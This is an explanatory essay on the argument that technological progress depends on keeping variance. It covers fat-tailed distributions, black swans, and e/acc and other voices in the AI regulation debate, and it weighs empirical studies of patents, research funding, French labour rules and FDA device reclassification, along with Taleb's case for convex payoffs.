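# Fat tails, black swans and the case for keeping variance in technological development

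## The argument for keeping variance and the terms it uses

The argument for variance concerns how far governments and companies should restrict new technology. Its supporters hold that most technological progress comes from a small number of unusual successes, and that rules meant to prevent bad results also prevent many of those successes. "Variance" is a statistical term for the spread of possible outcomes, though people in this debate also use it loosely to mean a diversity of approaches. Since about 2023, several writers and technologists have applied the argument to artificial intelligence, usually to oppose licensing, pauses or central control of research.

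Opponents accept much of this argument for ordinary technologies. They object that some rare outcomes are disasters from which nobody recovers, and that a society cannot welcome a wide range of outcomes when that range includes extinction. Both camps draw on the same mathematics of extreme events. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability, has made arguments that support each side. In a 2012 essay he praised trial and error with small losses, and in 2014 he and four co-authors demanded precaution wherever the loss would be total.

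### Variance, tails and fat tails

Variance is the average of the squared distances between each outcome and the average outcome. A venture that returns either 9 or 11 with equal chance has an average return of 10 and a variance of 1. A venture that returns either 0 or 20 with equal chance has the same average but a variance of 100. Outcomes at the same distance above and below the average count equally, so an investor who wants more 20s and no more 0s wants a change at only the high end of the distribution, which is not, strictly speaking, the same as wanting variance.

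The tails are the ends of a distribution, where the rare, extreme outcomes lie, with great successes in the right tail and great losses in the left. A tail is fat when extreme outcomes are common enough that a single one can dominate the total, and thin otherwise.

Taleb and his co-authors explain the difference between thin and fat tails in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) by comparing body weight with wealth. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together. As a rough illustration, if a person weighing 600 kilograms, close to the heaviest on record, joins 1,000 adults who weigh 80 kilograms on average, the newcomer accounts for less than 1% of the total weight. If someone with $100 billion joins 1,000 people who own $100,000 each on average, the newcomer holds 99.9% of the total wealth, and the average no longer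 describes anyone in the group.

The usual model for a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied incomes in the 1890s. If m is the smallest possible outcome, the chance that an outcome exceeds some larger value x is (m/x)^a. A smaller exponent a means a fatter tail. Making x ten times as large divides the chance of exceeding it by 10 if a is 1 and by 1,000 if a is 3.

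From this follows a short formula for concentration. The top fraction p of outcomes begins at the value m × p^(−1/a). Adding up everything above that value and dividing by the total gives the share that the top fraction holds:

share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a)

The formula requires *a* to be greater than 1, because at 1 or below the average is infinite and shares of the total are meaningless.

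Taleb has used the figure of one trial in 1,000 bringing half of all the gains. If p is 0.001 and the share is 0.5, then 1 − 1/a equals the logarithm of 0.5 divided by the logarithm of 0.001, or about 0.100. This makes a about 1.11, which is a very fat tail. The familiar rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth needs an a of about 1.16. The table gives the shares for several exponents.

| Exponent a | Share of the top 1 in 1,000 | Share of the top 1 in 100 | Variance |
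|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 50% | 63% | infinite |
| 1.5 | 10% | 22% | infinite |
| 2 | 3.2% | 10% | infinite |
| 3 | 1% | 4.6% | finite |

When a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite because the squares of the rare large outcomes grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sum has no limit. A statistician can still calculate the variance of any real set of data, but the figure does not settle as the data accumulate, and it jumps whenever a new record arrives. Real quantities have ceilings, since nobody can own more than all the wealth there is. A ceiling makes the variance finite, but that helps little if the result depends mainly on where the ceiling lies. In the domains that interest the supporters of variance, "more variance" therefore has to mean a fatter tail, larger stakes or something outside statistics, since it can hardly mean a higher value of the textbook number.

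A fat tail also makes experience a poor guide. If observers each watch 100 trials from the distribution in Taleb's example, about 90% of them (0.999^100) will see none of the top 1-in-1,000 outcomes, which produce half the gains. They might reasonably conclude that the whole activity was a disappointment. The same arithmetic applies to losses, so 100 trials without a disaster provide very little evidence about a disaster that happens once in 1,000 trials.

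### Black swans

A black swan is an event with extreme consequences that the people it affected did not foresee. Taleb and his co-authors use a stricter definition, which also requires the event to have been unforeseeable. That condition is hard to apply because it requires proof that nobody could have foreseen the event from the available evidence.

A fat tail is a property of a distribution and exists whether or not anyone has noticed it, but whether an event is a black swan depends on what a particular observer knew. Writers on technology often treat the two terms as synonyms. A lottery operator knows the odds of every prize, so even an extreme jackpot that astonishes the winner is no black swan to the operator. Before the financial crash of 2008, economic data since the 1980s had shown a stability that economists named the great moderation. According to *The Precautionary Principle*,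 people who relied on historical statistics were deceived by this record. The crash was a black swan to them, but not to the few investors who had bet against American mortgages.

Adding up past returns can support the claim that a handful of inventions bring most of the gains. It can't show that nobody could have named those inventions beforehand, because returns could be extremely unequal even in a field where skilled investors picked the winners. That second claim needs evidence about the forecasts people made and how they turned out.

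### The four premises

Supporters seldom write the argument out in full. As a chain of premises it runs:

1. Most of the gains from technology come from a few successes.
2. Nobody can pick those successes in advance.
3. Measures that cut off bad outcomes cut off good ones too.
4. Failed trials cost little, and society can recover from them.

It follows that measures which narrow the range of trials lose more in missing successes than they save in failures avoided.

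The conclusion depends on all four premises. If every project contributed equally to the gains, a rule that stopped a tenth of projects would lose about a tenth of the gains, which many people would accept for the sake of safety. If experts could recognise the winners, they could fund those and drop the rest. If a test caught only dangerous projects, it would not block the great successes. And if a failed trial could do irreparable damage, the harm avoided by stopping it might exceed any gain. Aaron Wildavsky and Adam Thierer, two American defenders of trial and error in policy, rely heavily on the idea that people learn from failures and carry on.

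For example, a funder might face a thousand projects that each cost 1 unit. One will pay 2,000 units and the others nothing, but nobody knows which one will pay. Funding them all costs 1,000 units and brings in 2,000, for a net gain of 1,000.

Suppose a committee now rejects the 100 strangest projects, and that those 100 contain the winner half the time. The funder saves 100 units, but expected receipts fall from 2,000 to 1,000. Since the funder still spends 900 units, rejecting a tenth of the projects cuts the expected net gain by nine tenths, from 1,000 to 100.

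Most of this damage comes from the committee's taste. If it had chosen the 100 rejections at random, it would have lost the winner only one time in ten, and the expected net gain would have been 900. If q is the chance that the rejected projects contain the winner, the expected net gain is 2,000 × (1 − q) − 900, or 1,100 − 2,000q. The committee improves on open funding whenever q is below 0.05, that is, when the strange projects contain the winner less than half as often as 100 projects chosen at random would. The arithmetic therefore can't settle whether caution destroys progress. To find out, one would have to measure q. The example also assumes that no project can lose more than the 1 unit it cost.

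### Who makes the argument

Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who runs the computing company Extropic, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The movement wants faster technological progress, particularly in AI. In a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he describes a tendency to suppress variance everywhere, from private thought to the running of companies and AI research. He counters that "maintaining variance ensures that the system is adaptive". He says that when ideas, companies, cultures, governments and currencies compete, resources flow to whichever arrangements lead to growth. The transcript sometimes has "variants" for "variance", probably because of a mishearing, though "variants" would fit much of what Verdon means.

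He compares a civilisation's research to a search algorithm, which explores more ground when it has more points to search from. He concludes that students and hobbyists should have access to AI systems and be able to help develop them. He also argues that "the strength of America is its variance", along with its adaptability and dynamism. He thinks free markets settle on useful technology much faster than central planners do, and that a country that closed off its AI research to keep it from rivals would give up its main advantage over them.

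Verdon's position is more qualified than his movement's slogans tend to suggest. He tells Fridman that systems work best at a balance between order and chaos, and that e/acc pushes towards chaos because he thought that balance was lacking. He also says that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and he expects customers to favour reliable products. He argues that society is too chaotic for anyone to calculate the probability that AI kills most people. Yet he also holds that the laws of physics make a better and grander future statistically likely, which seems hard to reconcile with that argument.

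Byrne Hobart, who writes a newsletter on finance and technology, and Tobias Huber, a writer and technology founder, come to the argument from economic history. In a 2023 RealClearBooks essay, *Against Safetyism*, they attacked what they call "safetyism" and wrote that scenarios of AI doom rest on questionable assumptions, such as that nobody can build safety measures into these systems. Their book *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation* followed in 2024. In the passage that Cafe Hayek used as its *Quotation of the Day…*, they argue that Silicon Valley's preoccupation with aligning AI to human aims could hold back the field so much that the preoccupation would "become an existential risk in itself". They group it with the opposition to nuclear power and fracking.

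Hobart and Huber express all four premises when discussing the book, but never list them together. *Are We Under-Bubbled?*, a review in The New Atlantis, reports their view that a few massive successes more than make up for the busts. On the difficulty of picking winners, Hobart's best example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He told City Journal (2024) that it was unclear which bomb design or which way of producing the fissile material would work, so the project tried several at once; with a smaller budget, it might have picked just one, and the wrong one. On caution, Huber complains in Blaze Media's *Masters of Boom* that people dwell on downsides and ignore extreme upsides, and says that the biggest risk for a civilisation is taking too few risks.

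Hobart and Huber use old investment bubbles as examples of cheap failure. The first investors in transatlantic cables lost their money, but the cables stayed on the seabed. A quarter of the American railway system was in bankruptcy by 1894, but the tracks still carried freight. These are good examples of failures in which investors bear the loss and the public keeps the asset. In other failures, the public bears the loss. Hobart himself mentions, in the conversation with City Journal, that the chemical company DuPont helped to develop leaded petrol, which gave the company a product to sell but caused serious brain damage. Hobart and Huber also acknowledge the crash of 2008, and they praise only bubbles that speed up innovation "under the right conditions".

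In Lux Capital's *Why financial booms and busts are the key to our progress*, Hobart illustrates how bubbles work with software companies that wrote programs too demanding for existing computers while chip makers designed processors too powerful for existing programs. Each side built its products expecting the other to deliver. Such interdependence can produce very large successes, but Taleb and his co-authors identify it as a source of very large losses, citing the banks of 2008. A society that wants the fat right tail from tightly linked investments should probably expect a fatter left tail too.

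The argument reached government policy in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that excessive regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quoted the speech a year later, after a new frontier model had led officials to reconsider. Verdon has restated his case several times in 2026, including in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a debate with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin's rival position, d/acc, also favours acceleration, but with more care to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

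Others who value dynamism have moved further from a hands-off policy, so agreement on the value of variance still leaves much of policy open. Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. After the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026 because of its hacking abilities, Ball argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that nationalising the leading AI companies would restrict the dynamism America needs, and that a licensing body would concentrate too much power. But he also concluded that AI "really is different" from computers and the internet, and that laissez-faire is unlikely to work. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) adopts the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" and even defends a controlled pace on accelerationist grounds.

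### Three meanings of variance

*Boom* (2024), a review of Hobart and Huber's book on the Bayesian Investor blog, grants that the book's praise of bubbles is somewhat true, partly because they redefine "bubble" in ways that help. The word "variance" causes similar trouble because people in the debate use it for the spread of outcomes, the diversity of approaches and the size of the stake, and an argument for one may be an argument against another.

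In the statistical sense, variance is the spread of outcomes, and it depends on whose outcomes one counts. In the thousand-project example, each project has a wide spread because it almost always loses 1 unit and very occasionally gains 1,999. The funder who backs all of them has no spread, because exactly one project wins and the net gain is always 1,000. When the committee removes the strangest projects, the funder gains 1,100 half the time and loses 900 the other half. Reducing the diversity of approaches therefore increases the spread of the funder's outcomes.

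Verdon usually uses "variance" to mean diversity of approaches. Besides the search algorithm, he offers an analogy from quantum computing, his former field. Engineers encode each piece of information across many fragile components so that a fault in one does not destroy it. For the same reason, he wants control over AI distributed among many organisations, and he fears its concentration in a few organisations more than he fears the machines. Distributing control is meant to make collapse less likely. It narrows the spread of outcomes for the system as a whole, so even a person who dislikes risk could endorse it. The Manhattan Project's parallel methods had the same effect. If four independent methods each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is one in sixteen.

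That calculation holds only if the methods are independent. If all four relied on the same faulty instrument, adding more methods that used it would not help. Verdon points out a similar problem in his own industry, where AI developers depend on Nvidia for chips, TSMC in Taiwan is the main manufacturer, and ASML makes the lithography machines used in production. Dozens of competing AI companies can look diverse while all relying on the same few suppliers. This is why Verdon says he wants to "explode the variance" of possible ways to do AI and build its hardware.

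Rules differ in how much diversity they remove. Worldwide real-time surveillance is at one extreme. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed it as a defence against inventions that would let small groups cause mass destruction, and AI Frontiers' *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* treats it as the clearest case of "stasist" thinking, which puts stability and control first. A law that makes companies pay for the harm their systems cause removes far less diversity. It may discourage some dangerous projects, but it leaves people free to pursue the same goals by many other routes. Verdon himself advocates liability.

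The size of the stake is how much can go wrong, or right, in a single trial. Doubling the money in each of the thousand projects doubles every gain and loss without adding a new idea. Hobart and Huber often praise diversity and large stakes together, because a bubble brings both. They credit bubbles with the power to "excessively fund trial-and-error innovation", a phrase that appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Bubble*. Such funding may pay for many trials, but it also involves far larger sums than sober investors would commit.

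Large stakes can conflict with diversity. If the funder puts all 1,000 units into one project chosen at random, and the payoff grows in proportion, the winning project would return 2 million. The expected net gain is still 1,000, the same as when the funder backed every project. But only one approach gets tried, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 the funder loses all the money. A funder who had only those 1,000 units could not then try again.

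## Whether breakthroughs come from rare outliers, and whether caution removes them

Economists have used data on patents, startups, scientific papers and medical devices to test the first three premises of the argument for variance. The data support the first premise well, that a small share of inventions brings most of the returns. They only partly support the second, that nobody can pick those inventions in advance. Whether caution removes them, the third premise, depends largely on the kind of caution.

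### How concentrated the gains are

*Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight datasets on the returns from inventions by companies and universities. The top 10% of each sample accounted for 48% to 93% of the returns. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that many failed projects are no reason to judge a technology programme harshly, since a few big successes determine its value. They also warned that backing many projects does not make the total return predictable. With returns this unequal, the total still depends on whether the portfolio contains one of the biggest winners.

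Patents follow a similar pattern. Owners in Europe must pay fees to keep a patent in force, and in 1986 the economist Ariel Pakes used their renewal decisions to estimate what the patents were worth. According to *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements*, he found that the top 10% of patents in France held 69% of the value and the bottom half held less than 2%. Value was somewhat less concentrated in Britain and Germany.

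About 55% of the startups that received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss. About 6% returned more than five times the investment and produced over half of the gross returns (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, 2014, cited in Thought Economics' article of the same title). PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) is bleaker, estimating that around 80% of venture investments return no more than the sum invested and fewer than 5% return at least twenty times that sum.

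Big successes are uncommon in these data, but far less rare than Taleb's one trial in 1,000. If 6% of startups are big successes, an investor who picks 50 at random has about a 95% chance of holding at least one. If only one in 1,000 is, the chance is about 5%.

Funds that hold many startups have less unequal results than the startups themselves. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* covers 2,906 venture funds, most of them small. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy* (2026), among those that started in 2017, a fund at the 90th percentile had reached 4.08 times the money its investors had paid in, compared with 1.89 times for the median fund. These multiples include the estimated value of the funds' unsold shares, so the final results could be quite different.

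Scientific citations are also very unequal. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) calculated that a life-science article from 2000 needed at least 57 citations to rank in the top 5% for its year, while the bottom quarter of articles typically had about three or fewer. Part of this gap may reflect fame, because researchers tend to find and cite papers that are already widely cited.

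The most profitable inventions are not always the most influential. IESE Business School gives the example of a 2002 Coca-Cola patent for carbonating drinks on demand, which other patents cited only four times in ten years but which ranked in the top 1% of its technological class for economic value. A 2000 patent from Healthetech, a small company working on wearable body monitors, was years ahead of its time and became a foundation for later devices. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, looked for such breakthroughs in patents from 1840 to 2010 by searching for texts that differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. Their measure correlates strongly with market value, so the Coca-Cola patent is probably not typical. The premise that breakthroughs come from rare outliers holds for both private returns and citations,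 though the two measures may identify different breakthroughs.

### Why factors that multiply each other produce fat tails

Many inventions need several things to go right. A new drug has to work in the body, cause only tolerable side effects and be practical to manufacture at scale, and doctors have to be willing to prescribe it. Excellent results on three of these cannot make up for complete failure on the fourth, so the drug's value is more like the product of these factors than their sum.

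For example, suppose ten independent factors determine a project's value, and each is 2 or 0.5 with equal chance. If the value is the sum of the factors, it ranges from 5 to 20 and averages 12.5. At least eight factors equal 2 in 5.5% of projects, and these projects account for 7.6% of the total value. If the value is instead the product of the factors, it ranges from about 0.001 to 1,024, and the same 5.5% of projects account for 68% of the total. The typical project, with five factors at 2 and five at 0.5, is then worth 1, while the average is 9.3.

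The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities of similar size tends towards a bell curve. The logarithm of the project's value therefore tends towards a bell curve, and the value itself towards what statisticians call a lognormal distribution. Multiplication over time has the same effect. When startups' values rise or fall by random percentages each month, the changes compound, and a few startups end up far ahead even if all of them faced the same odds.

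A lognormal distribution can be very unequal, but its statistical variance is always finite, and its far tail is thinner than that of a Pareto distribution. Based on Pakes's figures for the top 10% of patents, the table shows what each distribution would imply for the top 1 in 1,000.

| Country | Share of the bottom half | Share of the top 10% | Top 1 in 1,000, if lognormal | Top 1 in 1,000, if Pareto |
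|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.8% | 69% | 9% | 32% |
| United Kingdom | 3.3% | 56% | 5% | 17% |
| Germany | 7.3% | 47% | 3% | 11% |

Two distributions that match for the top 10% of patents can thus differ more than threefold for the very best ones. Supporters of variance often argue as if almost everything depended on a single extraordinary success, but figures for the top 10% are equally compatible with dozens of good inventions mattering more than the best one.

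### How well reviewers and investors pick the winners

Venture investors do not need to know in advance which startup will succeed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, argue that it is virtually impossible to know a new venture's potential without investing in stages and learning from each. Suppose that 100 startups each need 1 unit for a first stage and 9 for a second, and that one of them will pay 500. Funding both stages for all of them costs 1,000 units and loses 500. If the first stage reveals 80 of the failures and the investor drops them, the investor spends only 280 units and gains 220. The investor would still break even on average with a 44% chance of wrongly dropping the winner after the first stage.

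Funding projects in stages favours those that can show early results. A review of research funding on the blog Nintil describes a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which the best way to get breakthroughs is to fund many projects and end the unpromising ones early. But according to the review, researchers propose whatever they expect funders to support, so if they know that funders will cut off slow projects, they may never propose slow ones.

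Scientific reviewers have made some famous mistakes. In 1980, Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought that the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH awarded the grant and advised Capecchi to drop the third project, but he put almost all his effort into it. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Azoulay and colleagues open their paper with this story but acknowledge that it may be atypical. People rarely tell stories about scientists who ignored such advice and got nowhere.

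Reviewers seem to do better when they judge people rather than projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit research organisation, selects scientists for their record and promise and lets them choose their own projects. About a third of the 73 HHMI investigators whom Azoulay and colleagues studied later became members of the National Academy of Sciences, compared with 4.1% of a group of scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. Some of that difference may be due to HHMI's money, or to the votes of HHMI scientists already in the academy. But the investigators also had much stronger records than the prizewinners before HHMI chose them, so its reviewers had evidence on which to base their choices.

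NIH reviewers, who judge projects, scored grant applications from these HHMI scientists worse than those from the prize winners. The reviewers may have undervalued unusual work, although Azoulay and colleagues suggest that scientists with HHMI money may also have put less effort into their applications.

Some funders have relied heavily on personal judgement. Warren Weaver, who headed the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation for more than 20 years, told new staff to award fellowships only to candidates of unquestioned excellence and to refuse anyone they hesitated over. To know how many great scientists this policy missed, we would need a record of what the rejected candidates did later.

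The second premise is strongest for individual untested projects, and weaker for scientists with a track record and projects that have already produced some results.

### What happens when funders tolerate failure

HHMI's terms make it easier for scientists to take risks. The institute usually appoints them for five years and renews the appointment at least once. If it doesn't renew, it pays for two more years while the scientist looks for other money. The first review is lenient, and scientists can abandon a failing line of work without asking permission. The standard NIH grant, the R01, funds a particular project for three to five years, and reviewers often want preliminary results before they approve it.

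Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 early-career prize winners in the same fields, who depended on other funding, especially from the NIH. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group and compared how much each group's output changed. They left out 49 scientists who had no close counterpart in the other group.

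An HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39%, the number in the top 5% by citations by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists and the comparison group began to diverge only after four or five years. HHMI scientists also took up newer topics and moved further from their own earlier work.

HHMI scientists also produced 35% more flops than the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it ranked lower in citations than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment. This suggests that the HHMI scientists were not simply better, since better scientists should have failed less often. But flops increased about as much as total output did, so the proportion of flops probably changed little, while the proportion of papers in the top 1% rose by roughly two fifths. (The comparison is rough because the estimates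 come from different statistical models.) On this evidence, tolerance of failure extended the right tail much more than the left, although the count of flops excludes experiments that never led to a paper.

The main weakness of the study is that HHMI did not choose its scientists at random. According to Nintil, the HHMI scientists already had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the prize winners before their appointment. By the end of their careers, the unadjusted ratio had grown to 2.65. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for earlier publications and funding, but they could not adjust for qualities that only the jury noticed. They had no data on the scientists whom HHMI considered and narrowly rejected, who would have made a better comparison group.

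Given this objection, a supporter of variance cannot claim the full effect as evidence for both the second and third premises. If HHMI's terms caused the extra breakthroughs, the study supports the third premise, because it shows that ordinary grant rules had been suppressing them. If the jury instead recognised scientists who would have made those breakthroughs under any rules, the third premise loses its best evidence from science funding. The second premise also loses support, because the jury did pick the winners in advance.

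HHMI scientists also had generous research budgets, which complicates the comparison, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues do not claim that the NIH could apply the same terms to everyone.

### What regulation removes

Regulation can reduce innovation without affecting the most radical inventions. French law imposes new obligations on a company once it has 50 employees. For example, the company must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to measure how such rules affect patenting.

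French companies face extra rules once they reach 50 employees, so a company with 49 has a reason to avoid an invention that would make it grow. In data on 182,347 French companies from 1994 to 2007, the share with patents dipped among companies just below the threshold. Companies usually patented more when demand increased in their export markets, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. The second figure is quite uncertain and can range from 2.9% to 9.2%, depending on how quickly extra research is assumed to yield less.

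Almost all of the loss was in incremental innovation. Aghion and colleagues found no significant effect among the 10% of patents with the most citations in their field and year. Their explanation is that a small improvement that takes a company over the threshold, from 49 employees to 51, may bring in less than the new obligations cost, but a major invention is still worth pursuing. They got a similar result when they instead counted a patent as radical if its wording differed greatly from that of earlier patents in its field. The two tests are largely independent, since the correlation between citations and novelty of wording was only 0.1. However, only 4,084 of the companies patented anything, so a modest loss of radical inventions could have gone unnoticed.

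The French data also weaken the first premise a little. A company's employment grew two to three times as much after a radical patent as after an incremental one. But incremental patents were about nine times as numerous, so radical patents would account for only about 18% to 25% of the combined effect. These figures exclude gains to the company's customers and imitators, which may be where radical inventions matter most.

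Griffith and Macartney (2014), whom Aghion and colleagues cite, came to the opposite conclusion. They compared subsidiaries of multinationals in countries with different levels of employment protection, and found that strong protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. Countries differ in many ways besides labour law, so the comparison within France is probably more reliable. It tells us less about companies far from the threshold, though, and neither study covers product safety rules.

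Medical devices offer a more direct test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices generally have to provide clinical evidence before selling them, at an average cost of $75 million. Makers of Class II devices typically have to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which costs about $24 million. For Class I devices, it is generally enough to register the factory. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II and 56 that moved from Class II to Class I with similar types that stayed where they were.

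After the FDA moved types of medical device from Class III to the less strict Class II, patents and submissions of new devices more than doubled. The new patents attracted two to three times as many citations as earlier ones and had about twice the market value, so the strict rules had been holding back some valuable work. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850%, and those with the most experience by about 50%. This suggests the cost and difficulty of approval had kept many newcomers out. The number of serious injuries and deaths did not change by a statistically significant amount, although Rogers's preferred estimate points to more hospitalisations.

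Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on patents. They rose by 62%, which was not statistically significant in the preferred comparison. Safety improved, with 61% to 71% fewer hospitalisations a year. Rogers attributes the improvement to lawsuits. Manufacturers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by showing they had complied with FDA rules, but they lost this defence when the devices moved to Class I. Large companies, which cannot easily escape damages through bankruptcy, improved safety more than small ones. When the FDA moved another group of devices down in 2015, their makers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not improve.

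In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler questioned the safety figures in an earlier draft of Rogers's paper. The FDA's database of injuries began to include reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, and many of the moves to Class I happened in the same decade. A comparison of injuries before and after a move may therefore partly measure changes in reporting. The December 2025 version also uses the share of serious events among all reports, which should be less sensitive to such changes. Fiedler also doubted that other Class III devices would respond the same way, because the FDA had chosen unusual ones to move.

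After the FDA eased the rules for a type of device, the share of serious events tended to rise if the type was young and fall if it was old. The change from rise to fall came about 30 years after the device's introduction for moves out of Class III, and about 63 years after it for moves out of Class II. In the Class III cases, innovation also increased most among the younger types, so easing the rules was most likely to cause harm where it increased innovation most. All of these types were already established, so Rogers's results concern improvements to existing technology, not the appearance of radically new technology.

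The third premise therefore holds for only some measures. A modest cost that falls on every growing company discourages small improvements first, because large ones are still worth the expense. A long and expensive approval process can also stop valuable projects, particularly those of small inventors who must raise the money before selling anything. In the example of the thousand projects, the French rules would be like a committee that rejects many projects but seldom the winner.

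### What the records leave out

All of these data come from projects that had already passed some selection. Patent records leave out unpatented ideas, venture records leave out unfunded startups, and citation counts leave out unpublished experiments. Including the missing failures would probably make success look even rarer. If ten inventions out of 100 earned 70% of the returns, and another 900 attempts failed without leaving a record, those ten would make up 1% of all attempts instead of 10%. Successes that rules prevented are harder to estimate, because a project that never happened leaves no patent or citation. Researchers can detect these losses only by comparing similar activities under different rules, as Rogers did.

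Most of these studies also define success as profit or attention. By that standard, leaded petrol was a success for as long as it sold, even though it damaged public health. Only Rogers measured harm to the public alongside innovation.

No failure in the fields these studies cover could have destroyed the whole system around it. A startup investor can lose at most the entire stake, and a failed experiment uses up a grant. A dangerous medical device can kill patients, but doctors can stop using it, and the FDA can tighten the rules again. Even a complete record of such failures would include none that ended all further trials, so these studies cannot test the fourth premise for technologies that might cause such a failure.

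## Convex payoffs: when more variance brings more gain

The fourth premise, that failed trials lose little, also explains why a wide spread of outcomes can raise the average gain. In *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, Taleb (2012) argues that trial and error succeeds only where errors bring small losses and successes bring large gains. A payoff with this shape is convex. Chance by definition favours nobody in the long run, and errors also crash planes and bring down buildings, so he thinks historians of technology ask the wrong question when they debate whether discoveries come from luck or from planned research. In *Trial With Small Error*, a talk at Stanford, Taleb (2013) called "trial and error" a misnomer and offered the talk's title as a better name.

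A player who wins or loses the stake on a fair coin toss gains nothing on average, whether the stake is 1 unit or 2. If the player keeps the winnings but doesn't bear the losses, the average gain is 0.5 at a stake of 1 and 1 at a stake of 2, although the odds of winning are the same in both games.

### Jensen's inequality

The mathematics behind this goes back to the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, who proved the general result in 1906. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For any convex payoff f, the average of the payoffs is at least as large as the payoff of the average outcome:

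E[f(x)] ≥ f(E[x])

Here E stands for the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. Taleb uses the payoff max(x, 0), which equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. In the coin toss with a stake of 1, the average outcome is 0, which gives a payoff of 0, but the average payoff is 0.5. Taleb calls the difference between the average payoff and the payoff of the average outcome the convexity bias. It grows as the outcomes spread further around the same average.

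For a concave payoff, which curves the other way, the inequality reverses and more spread lowers the average payoff. Taleb gives the example of a flight, which may arrive a few minutes early but many hours late, so extra uncertainty makes the average arrival later.

If x follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ (the square root of the variance), the average of max(x, 0) is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the average gain.

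Spread matters even more when the typical trial is bad. If the average outcome is −1, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the average payoff from 0.08 to 0.40. A funder can therefore have good reason to back a strange project that reviewers rightly expect to fail.

Taleb also ran a simulation in which tinkering with a convex payoff far outperformed knowledge without one. He concludes that, when there is enough uncertainty, improving the payoff helps more than knowing what to look for. The result depends on how much the knowledge raises the average outcome. If it adds 0.5, a researcher who has to accept bad results averages 0.5, compared with the blind tinkerer's 0.4 at a standard deviation of 1 and 0.8 at a standard deviation of 2. A researcher who has the same knowledge and can discard bad results averages 0.7 even at a standard deviation of 1, so a funder doesn't need to choose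 between knowledge and a convex payoff.

### The option to discard bad results

In research, convexity usually comes from an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to keep a result. Taleb describes a cook who adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the change only if it improves the dish. In his account, the German scientist Gerhard Domagk found early antimicrobial drugs in much the same way, by trying hundreds of dyes without understanding much of the biology.

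Taleb adds that genetic mutations have no downside, because evolution keeps only the improvements. This is roughly true for a species, but an organism with a harmful mutation may die of it. Technology can divide gains and losses similarly. If a company can withdraw a dangerous product and lose little, its payoff is convex, but the payoff is concave for customers the product has injured, who cannot undo the harm.

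The option also depends on recognising a bad result before it does much harm. A cook can do this by tasting a spoonful before serving the dish, but drivers burned leaded petrol for decades before governments banned it.

Researchers gain more from variance when they can discard bad results more often. Taleb says that five one-year options in a row are "vastly more valuable" than a single five-year option. Suppose that a project's value changes each year by a random amount with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Researchers who can reject each bad year's changes gain about 2.0 on average over five years. If they can only accept or reject the five-year total, they gain about 0.9, because good and bad years partly cancel out. The comparison leaves out the cost of the reviews, and it applies only if a bad year is not a necessary step towards a good one.

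### Spreading money over many trials

Taleb recommends dividing a budget equally among as many trials as possible, which he calls the 1/N rule. If each independent trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of great success, a funder who backs 1,000 trials has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a funder who backs 3,000 has a 95% chance.

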